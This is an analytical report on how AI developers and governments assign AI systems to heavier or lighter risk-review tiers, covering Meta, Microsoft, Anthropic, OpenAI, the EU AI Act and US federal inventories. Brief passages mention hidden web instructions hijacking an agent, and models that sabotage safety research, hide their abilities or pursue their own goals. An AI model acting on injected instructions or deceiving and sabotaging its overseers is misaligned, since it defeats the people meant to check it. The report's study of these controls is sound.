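According to the documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments and was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that nobody had reviewed.

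These statements could all be true. A project that affects teenagers can be low-risk if it only rewords a menu, and nine in ten updates may well be minor at a company that constantly adjusts its apps. The two accounts conflict only if a meaningful number of risky projects get automatic approval, and neither account gives that number. Calling the automated decisions low-risk does not show that they are, because the label comes from the same sorting process that the critics distrust.

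The people NPR interviewed disagreed about the likely effect. A former executive expected risk to rise as more launches went ahead with less scrutiny. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought automated flagging could cut duplicated work. She also thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it. Her argument is strongest for repeat cases, where reviewers have already worked out the right conditions, and weaker for projects that only look like repeats.

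In March 2026, Meta published *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* by Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products. Protti reports that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin. AI now fills in much of that paperwork, finds the relevant requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems during development.

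Software that reads a feature's code could fix one weakness of the questionnaire. If a team reports that the feature does not use location, the software can check whether the code requests it. But code doesn't show how people will use the feature, so this check might still miss the neighbourhood problem.

Protti also writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. That suggests more human involvement than the 2025 slide did. Meta may have added checks since then, or the experts may check only a sample of decisions. The post doesn't make clear which, and it describes manual processes as "the fallback — not the default".

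Neither Protti's post nor Meta's reply to NPR gives an error rate, an audit result or the number of automated decisions that experts reversed. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figure. At Meta's scale, even a low error rate would matter. "Tens of thousands" of reviews means at least 20,000 a year. If 90 per cent of those were automatic and 1 per cent of the automatic reviews chose too light a tier, at least 180 projects a year would be misclassified. This is a rough estimate, because the 90 per cent was a plan and may not cover the same set of reviews.

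Meta might be able to estimate its errors from the exception it already makes for the European Union. An internal announcement said that decisions about products and data there would stay with the company's European headquarters in Ireland. If people there still review features that software approves elsewhere, Meta could count how often they demand changes that the software did not. It would have to exclude changes that only European law required, since that law is stricter in places.

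### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft publishes more about what sends a project to its heavier tier. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three triggers for what the company calls a Sensitive Use review. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might;
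- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might.

Microsoft teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any such use and take additional governance steps, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its submission to an international reporting scheme. The triggers include foreseeable misuse, so they cover more than the uses designers intend. The benefits chatbot's team would have had to consider that employees might type in their diagnoses.

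The Sensitive Uses team has received more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. The latest figure is about double the average for the earlier years, which was roughly 230 a year. More than 30 per cent of the cases in those 12 months involved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) or similar products. Nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

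A separate process covers generative AI products and features more broadly, and it handled nearly 2,500 cases in the same year. Employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software routes them to the requirements that fit their project. Microsoft recently updated the rules behind this routing and added quality control to check that the assessments suit the release. The case counts measure the reviewers' workload, not how many risky projects the routing missed.

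The counts also don't give the exact share of projects that get the heavier review, because some Sensitive Use cases may be among the 2,500. Sensitive Use cases made up between 15 and 18 per cent of all cases, depending on the overlap. This share isn't comparable to the about 10 per cent of assessments that Meta planned to leave to people, because Microsoft's other cases also went to experts for guidance, and its figures cover AI projects, whereas Meta's cover product changes of every kind.

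Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers, shows what a Sensitive Use review involves. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They identified several main risks, including that instructions hidden in a web page or document could take control of the agent. Cowork now requires a user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

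Cowork qualified for the review because of its agentic capabilities, although none of the three published triggers mentions them. The reviewers may have foreseen a misuse that met one of the triggers, or the company may apply the tier to more cases than it lists. Either way, a developer reading only the list could easily have concluded that an email and calendar assistant did not qualify.

Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's health records and wearable data, was a more obvious candidate for review. The reviewers worried that users would leave out important details, so the product asks follow-up questions. For example, someone might ask about a sore calf without mentioning a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. More than 250 clinicians tested the product alongside members of the public, and the first release, in May 2026, went only to selected adults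 in the US.

Microsoft's triggers concern the harm a system could do, while Meta's public statements put more emphasis on whether a case is novel or complex, although Protti also mentions "high-impact" ones. The difference matters for uses that are familiar but dangerous, such as ranking job applicants. A company's tenth program for this is not novel, so a scheme that reserved expert review for new problems might approve it automatically. Under Microsoft's first trigger, it would still get a Sensitive Use review. However, a list of harms can miss a new kind of system, and in 2025 Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine capabilities, such as long-term memory, that its policies might not yet cover.

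### When a new model relies on an old assessment

Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes reviews of every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release in its own Phi series. When a rule covers every release, none can be misclassified as exempt from review, but reviewers still have to decide how much earlier work to reuse.

Microsoft, for example, tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, released in 2025, without safety filters, then with them, then against its own hostile prompts and a public benchmark, and finally for risks to children. MAI-Image-2, released in spring 2026, started with the same filters. Microsoft inspected more than 2,000 of the new model's images by hand, found very few that might be harmful, and judged the model's risk to be low and consistent with its predecessor's. It kept the existing safeguards and added others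 when it made the model available to outside developers.

A sample of 2,000 images should reveal common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If one image in 10,000 were seriously harmful, the sample would have about a four-in-five chance of containing none, yet every million images would include about 100. Microsoft also used an automated testing system that it had built after the first launch. Even so, it could establish that the new model was "consistent with the earlier model" only as far as its tests could detect.

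Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has several times changed its rule for when to reassess its models. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A fixed interval is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on how much a model has changed.

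The company also admitted that some evaluations had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. Errors of this kind nearly always make a model look less capable than it is, so it may be placed in too lenient a tier.

By February 2026 Anthropic was having trouble applying a different rule, which required a detailed argument about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals once the model passed a certain level of ability in AI research. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level, but acknowledged that showing a model was below it was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude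 Opus 4.5.

That promise replaced a hard question about an absolute level of ability with an easier comparison between two models. Because the comparison was always with Opus 4.5, small improvements would add up until the latest model clearly exceeded it. Someone at the developer still has to decide what "clearly" means.

Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together. Between regular reports, off-cycle updates cover individual models, under rules the company revised in May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July, also recommends rules for the whole industry and accepts in a footnote that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new one for each release. This saves repeated work on near-identical models. It also makes the category's boundary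 important, because a model wrongly placed inside it would be covered by conclusions that don't apply to it.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. An independent reviewer must examine a report on a "highly capable" model if Anthropic deems the report significantly redacted. This rule leaves the company to judge whether its own redactions are significant. The trust's power to request an outside review, which Anthropic granted in April 2026, partly makes up for that weakness.

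Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classifies a model separately for each kind of risk. For example, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, as "High" for biology, like its other recent models, and reused the safeguards it had built for the GPT-5 family. It decided that the model did not reach High for AI self-improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

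Classifying by risk makes it easier to reuse earlier work safely, because a new model can inherit its predecessors' biology safeguards and still have its hacking skills examined afresh. The heavier cybersecurity tier also limited access to the model. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for ordinary programming, but that OpenAI was withholding the full access customers would need to automate it at scale. OpenAI reserved more sensitive security work for vetted professionals.

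### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's code of practice has the most detailed public rule for relying on an earlier model. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting give OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models whose providers have these duties.

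The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) normally requires a company that signs it to complete a full assessment before releasing such a model. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The code allows lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

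A model must meet three conditions to serve as the reference for a given risk. First, it must have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with a report delivered to the EU's AI Office. Second, the company must know enough about the model's design and behaviour, which is presumed under the code for a company's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

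The new model then has to pass a comparison with the reference:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

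The company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the scores and in what it knows about the reference model. It must also justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, so officials have a record of the claim and can challenge it.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks and report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with a justification of the comparison |
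| Testing by outside evaluators before release | Yes, unless the company can't find qualified ones | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No |
| Updated report at least every six months | Yes, for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | No, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the report | Where needed to assess or reduce risk | No |

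The last row is based on Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The provision mostly removes external scrutiny, so a company that misjudges the comparison also misses the independent testing that could have exposed the mistake, much as a wrongly exempted study misses its later reviews.

The rule is probably most useful for smaller versions of a company's best model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little more to do for them. This is a good use of the rule, because the smaller models should be less capable and outside testers can concentrate on the largest. A company could not honestly use the rule for a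 new flagship that clearly beats the old one on benchmarks.

The provision has weaknesses familiar from medical device regulation. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, just as some US devices trace their clearance to products sold before 1976. The benchmarks may also miss an important difference. A model that scores no higher than its reference but can operate a computer by itself may be able to carry out an attack that the reference could only describe. The third condition should catch this if the company recognises the difference as relevant.

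Chains of comparisons could also be a problem. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the last on a 100-point test, and the company dismisses each gain as minor. After five releases, the latest model would be ten points above the only one that outsiders had tested. A strict reading of the code prevents this, because a model that skipped outside testing has not completed the full assessment, so it cannot become a reference. But a company might argue that its model completed every part of the assessment that applied to it, and the definitions do not directly rule that out. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to keep the code's application consistent, according to the European Commission, and it would be a natural place to settle the question.

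If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time in AI development, and models that resemble the reference may well share its flaws. But the code also has a faster safeguard, which requires a company to update its report within a reasonable time if it has grounds to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds. The code lists a serious incident involving a similar model as one example of such grounds.

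### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused it of skipping safeguards that its own safety framework required. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow such frameworks and bars misleading statements about compliance. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law, with possible fines in the millions of dollars.

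OpenAI and The Midas Project agreed that the model belonged in the High tier for cybersecurity but disagreed about what that tier required. The Midas Project argued that a High rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

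OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

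The dispute therefore contains a question about the rule and a question about the model.

| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A High cybersecurity rating is enough** | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| **The rule also requires long-range autonomy** | Safeguards not required | Safeguards required |

OpenAI was free to leave the safeguards out only if it is right on both questions, so The Midas Project's case holds if it is right on either one and the safeguards really were missing.

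The question about the rule depends on what the framework said when OpenAI released the model and on who has the authority to interpret it, so more testing cannot settle it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project objected that even if the wording was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. The objection is strong because, according to the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, the law lets a company change its plan as needed as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. A short amendment a week earlier would have prevented most of the dispute. If developers can instead interpret an unclear rule in their own favour at launch, a legal duty to follow the framework constrains them much less.

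Anthropic had run into a milder version of the same problem in 2024. It replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of model autonomy without amending its policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment. It later disclosed this itself, clarified the text and said it intended to resolve ambiguities proactively. No law made its policy binding at the time, so it risked less by admitting the lapse than OpenAI might have by making a similar admission.

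Evidence could settle the question about the model, but the available evidence was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but not proof that it was wrong, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level of autonomy intended in the framework.

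OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in the two areas. It placed the model in the High tier for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model belonged there, but it left out the autonomy safeguards because it had no positive result. A company can have good reasons for such a difference, since treating every unproven danger as real would put nearly every model in the strictest tier. But the default for uncertain cases should be in the rule before testing begins, so that nobody chooses it after seeing which answer would delay the launch.

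In February 2026 the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

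## How governments let AI systems leave the high-risk tier

OpenAI was interpreting its own rule. For many AI uses in Europe and in US federal agencies, a government writes the rule and lists the uses that belong in the heavy tier. The EU's list includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. The US list has 15 categories of federal use, including medical devices, immigration decisions and the screening of job applicants. But a use on either list can still leave the heavy tier. In the EU, the company that supplies the system makes the first decision on whether it does, and in the US, the agency that uses the system makes it.

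Lists of high-risk AI systems need exemptions because they classify systems by area of use. Recruitment software, for example, includes programs that reject applicants and programs that book interview rooms, and testing a room-booking program for discrimination would be wasteful. But whoever claims an exemption also avoids the high-risk tier's requirements, which creates an incentive to misclassify systems.

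### The EU's exception for minor tasks

The listed areas are in the AI Act's Annex III. A system intended for one of them counts as high-risk unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, finds that an exception in Article 6(3) applies. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out four conditions, any one of which can be enough. The system must:

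- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in decision-making without replacing or influencing human assessment; or
- do preparatory work for an assessment that a person will still meaningfully review.

Whichever condition the provider relies on, the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision in a way that could harm the people concerned. A listed system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. Under EU data-protection law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

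The bar on profiling is easier to check than the rest of the rule. An outsider can usually tell from a system's output whether it evaluates individuals, but applying "materially influence" requires the kind of judgement that the participants in Hanif's experiment disagreed on.

Some of the listed areas have their own exceptions. For example, software that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software for detecting financial fraud is not. The European Commission interprets the fraud exception narrowly, so a lender could not use it for a credit-scoring program that also detects some fraud.

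### A recruitment example

Suppose a company sells software to employers that receive thousands of job applications. The first version copies each applicant's qualifications and past jobs into a table and flags duplicate applications. Recruiters still read every CV. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, list both tasks among those that can stay out of the high-risk tier if they do not affect the substance of a decision. The company could reasonably claim the exception for a narrow procedural task.

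The second version adds a score out of 100 for how well each applicant fits the job. This is profiling, so the provider cannot use the exception, even if recruiters promise to read every CV and treat the score as advice.

The third version gives no score, but it hides applications that lack a required certificate. The provider should probably classify it as high-risk, because tools that filter candidates will typically be high-risk under the draft guidelines. The provider might call the task procedural because the software only applies the employer's rule, but a recruiter might never see an application from someone whose certificate has a different name in another country.

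The provider could also try selling the table and the score as two products, each of which looks minor. DLA Piper reports that the draft rules this out, because the assessment must consider whether the tools together shape the outcome. Under the draft, a provider that markets a general-purpose assistant for hiring also cannot keep it out of the high-risk tier by excluding that use in the terms of service.

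These answers depend on how employers use the software, which the provider has to predict. A recruiter with 3,000 applications might sort the first version's table by university and read only the top 50 rows. The software would then strongly influence who gets an interview, even though it only fills in a table. The provider could reduce this risk by asking early customers how they use the table, or by leaving out the option to sort it.

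The Commission was due to publish the guidelines in February 2026. It took comments on the draft until 23 July, and the final text may differ. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Documentation, registration and the new start date

A provider that claims the exception must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database and give them to the authorities if they ask. The Act therefore requires a record of the decision to take a system out of the high-risk tier, which is more likely to hide a risk than a decision to move one up. The US rules for research boards require reasons only for moving a listed study up to full review.

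The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It kept registration but reduced the information providers must enter, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The database's usefulness will depend on what information providers must still enter. A rejected applicant or a competitor can challenge a hiring tool's exemption if the entry includes the reason for it, but if the entry has little more than a name and a contact address, they would learn only that the tool exists.

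The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules for systems in the listed areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In November 2027, a company could therefore launch a program that ranks job applicants and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements or claiming an exception. The delay has a practical justification, because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready.

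The amendments also move the boundary of the high-risk tier by narrowing the definition of "safety component", the term that confused engineers in Schnitzer's study. AI that only assists users or optimises a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. Products that leave the tier this way do not need the Article 6(3) exception, so they will not appear among the systems that claimed it.

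No count of self-exempted systems exists yet, because the duties have not started. Even a complete database would miss some errors, because a provider that doesn't realize its product falls in a listed area won't register it. Regulators will be able to overrule a provider's classification, but only after they find the system.

### The US presumption

US federal agencies have already made hundreds of these decisions and published many of them. Their rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Under the memo, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain other interests such as critical infrastructure.

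The memo presumes that uses in the 15 listed categories are high-impact. An official who decides that one of these uses is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reopen the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision and its justification.

High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment reviewed by someone outside the project, ongoing monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal where appropriate, and users and the public should be able to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the AI.

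Agencies have two other ways to avoid some or all of these requirements. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer approves it. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. A waiver requires a risk assessment specific to the system, and the officer must certify it again every year. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined about 20 agency plans, and none confirmed that the agency had granted a waiver. Agencies may have little need for waivers when they can decide that a use is not high-impact.

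| | EU AI Act | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The company that supplies the system | An official at the agency that uses it |
| Main test for leaving the tier | The task is minor and does not materially influence a decision | The output is not "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects |
| Uses that can never leave | Those that profile people | None |
| Record of the decision | Written assessment and database entry | Written explanation and public summary |
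| Safeguards due | From December 2027 | By April 2026 |

One weakness of the US rule is that its list of 15 categories covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. Read literally, this requires officials to settle the hardest question, whether the output is a principal basis, before the presumption applies. An official who thinks it is not could conclude that the use was never on the list and label it "not high-impact" without writing a justification. Agencies that acknowledge the presumption and explain why a use is exempt are being more open than the wording requires.

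### The 2025 inventory

Each year, most federal agencies must list their AI uses and state whether each is high-impact. The consolidated inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies classified 445 (12 per cent) as high-impact. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but agencies judged that they were not. These shares vary widely between agencies.

| Agency | All reported uses | High-impact | Share |
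|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

These figures are from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data file. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the same totals, including VA's 215 high-impact uses, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* also finds 110 exempted uses in the consolidated inventory. Searching the file for "high-impact" returns 555 uses because the label on the 110 exempted uses also contains that phrase.

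Other published figures conflict. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, counts 41 agencies and 69 per cent growth in a year, while Government Executive counts 56 agencies and 105 per cent growth. Most of the difference in growth comes from the 2024 totals. Government Executive uses 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130.

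Of the 3,611 entries, 1,040 were in full use, at least 1,479 were still being developed or purchased, and 314 had been retired. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most pure research. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report 20 common office uses collectively, such as drafting documents or summarising meetings, unless a particular use is high-impact. An agency that listed these tools one by one would lower its high-impact share without changing how it treated any risky use.

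The share of AI uses in the heavy tier depends partly on what agencies report. Across government, that share fell from 16.5 per cent in the 2024 inventory to 12.3 per cent in the 2025 one. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mainly because it began to include research and development projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14 per cent, so its longer list accounts for roughly a third of the apparent fall.

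### What agencies exempted

DHS made heavy use of the exemption. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that 46 of the department's active AI uses were exempt in January 2026, almost as many as the 51 it classified as high-impact. HHS exempted 13 and kept two as high-impact. The rest of the government exempted only about 50 uses and classified nearly 390 as high-impact.

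One of the exempted DHS tools helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people to deport. Its entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes Palantir software that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to produce leads for officers. DHS argues that the AI only extracts and standardises addresses, that officers check the results, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

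This account of one step in the process is plausible, since an officer who compares each address with the original warrant would catch most mistakes. But a busy officer may check only that the address looks complete, and the address determines which door officers knock on. The entry doesn't include how often the software gets an address wrong or how often officers correct it, so a reader cannot tell whether the human check makes the AI's contribution minor.

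The memo also allows a tool to be found high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an officer's review alone does not rule out that finding. DHS has applied that principle elsewhere. Its *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* describes a border-security tool that looks for possible threats in social media posts and presents them to an officer for manual review. DHS classifies the tool as high-impact, even though it notes that the output is not the sole basis for any decision.

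Two of the exempted HHS uses concern children in the care of its Office of Refugee Resettlement. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*, one organises information about parents separated from their children at the border. Border officials send this information as blocks of text, sometimes with required details missing, and the AI makes it searchable and checks it for gaps. In 2024 HHS classified the tool as affecting safety, but a year later it decided that extracting data from these notices was too narrow a task to be a principal basis for a decision.

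The other use is processing "notices of concern", reports about the safety of children who have left the office's care. Hundreds arrive each day, and the team that reads them is understaffed. A very similar entry in 2024 described AI that would also recommend which reports to read first. The 2025 entry mentions only data extraction and checks for completeness.

If HHS removed the ranking, the lighter label makes sense, because a wrong ranking could leave a report of abuse unread for days, while a missing postcode is usually less serious. But if staff still use the extracted data to decide what to read first, much of the original risk remains despite the narrower description. The published entry does not show which is true, and HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about its inventory.

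Some uses that look at least as consequential are not among the 110 at all.

| Use | What the AI does | Label in the 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| ICE enforcement leads | Extracts addresses from criminal records | Presumed high-impact, then exempted |
| HHS notices of concern | Extracts data from reports about children's safety | Presumed high-impact, then exempted |
| ICE tip line | Summarises and categorises tips from the public | Not high-impact |
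| HHS scholarships (planned) | Makes a first cut at scoring applicants' essays | Not high-impact |
| Border social media analysis | Finds possible threats for an officer to review | High-impact |
| ICE recruitment | Scores applicants' résumés | High-impact |

DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* gives the tip-line tool the ordinary "not high-impact" label, although the tool helps staff find urgent tips faster. The HHS scholarship tool has the same label, even though HHS put it in the heavier tier in 2024. That tool scores essays, which is much closer to deciding about a person than extracting a postcode, and a company in the EU would have trouble avoiding the profiling bar with it. These two entries suggest that the 110 exemptions understate how many listed uses agencies have kept out of the heavier tier.

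### Do different missions explain the gap?

VA runs one of the largest hospital systems in the US, and the medically relevant functions of medical devices are on OMB's list. Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) quotes a VA spokesperson as saying that a large proportion of the department's AI uses were FDA-cleared devices. HHS, by contrast, funds research, regulates drugs and pays for health insurance, and software that helps a scientist screen molecules is not used to make decisions about patients.

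By a rough count, hospitals alone can't account for VA's high-impact total unless VA left the topic blank on many medical entries in the inventory. Brookings counts 166 health and medical uses at VA and 89 at HHS. Even if all 166 of VA's were high-impact, another 49 of its high-impact uses would fall outside that category. VA's high-impact entries include a voice bot for its call centres and a program that detects unusual activity on its computer network.

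The same figures can be used to estimate how many high-impact uses HHS should have. VA reported 201 uses outside the health category. Even if all 201 were high-impact, which is very unlikely, VA's other 14 high-impact uses must have been health uses, or 8 per cent of its 166 health uses. At that minimum rate, HHS's 89 health uses would include seven or eight high-impact ones, but HHS reported only two in its whole inventory. The estimate assumes that health uses at the two departments are equally risky, and HHS's may well be safer because more of them support research. But HHS also runs programmes that decide who gets health insurance and who may take custody of a child, so the nature of its work alone seems unlikely to explain why it reported only 0.4 per cent of its uses as high-impact.

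The same explanation is more convincing in NASA's case. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of the agency's AI in research, and that NASA had assessed the impact of every use.

### Do agencies read the rule differently?

"A principal basis" can mean an important reason or the main reason. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argues that the phrase requires only an important factor, but that DHS applied it narrowly in 2024 by excluding many tools whose output a person reviews. The word "a" supports the broader reading, because it allows a decision to have several principal bases. Brookings describes the test as "*the* principal basis", which is stricter than OMB's wording and suggests how easily an official could make the same change without noticing.

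Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision, since AI often informs a person who then decides. She thought asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier. That question would produce more consistent answers, but it would also bring many minor tools into the high-risk tier, including the software that copies CVs into a table. OMB would then need something like the EU's exception for procedural tasks, and agencies would argue about what that exception covers.

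Agencies also use different procedures. The Energy Department wrote a checklist, the Transportation Department has an expert committee that advises on each case, and the Labor Department uses an assessment form. According to HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (September 2025), the department still expected to develop "clear metrics" for judging high-impact uses. HHS published its inventory a few months later, so its divisions may have classified many of the 447 uses without a common standard.

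HHS's share was also low in 2024, when it put only four of 271 uses in the heavier category under the previous administration's similar rules. So a sudden attempt to avoid the new rules probably doesn't explain most of the gap. HHS may have read both sets of rules narrowly, or it may have been failing to identify risky uses for at least two years.

DHS has also been fairly consistent in how often it grants exemptions. In 2024 it exempted 27 uses and put 39 in the heavier category (DHS, 2024). Exemptions made up 41 per cent of the two groups combined in 2024 and 47 per cent in January 2026, a modest rise given how many new tools the department was adding.

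Across the government, Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries in the two inventories by agency and name. About 85 per cent of the uses that agencies had put in the heavier category in 2024 stayed there. Agencies moved 32 out of it and eight into it. They cited the "principal basis" test for more than half of the downgrades. The four-to-one ratio may be a sign of risk creep, but the rule changed between the inventories, and some tools may have changed too. The matching also leaves out any use that an agency renamed, as HHS apparently did with its notices of concern.

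### Signs of under-classification

An agency that reads the rule differently will under-classify systems if its reading is wrong. Critics suspect that some agencies chose the reading that saved them work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the published reasons were only two sentences long, too short to show whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or opportunistically. ICE's entry for its address tool gives a longer explanation, but it mostly describes how officers are supposed to work and offers no evidence that they work that way.

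Several agencies revised their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, when they had to stop high-impact uses that lacked the required safeguards. Some removed the high-impact label from particular uses. The timing adds to the suspicion, because removing the label would let an agency keep an unready tool running. But an agency might also have removed it after finally studying the tool carefully in order to comply.

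FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes revisions that DHS published in July. The department exempted an identity-checking app for travellers that it had previously called high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted what it had reported about the app's safeguards. DHS did explain why it downgraded a database with facial recognition that officers use when screening visa applications, describing the database as an advanced search tool. It also moved an airport-security tool up to high-impact.

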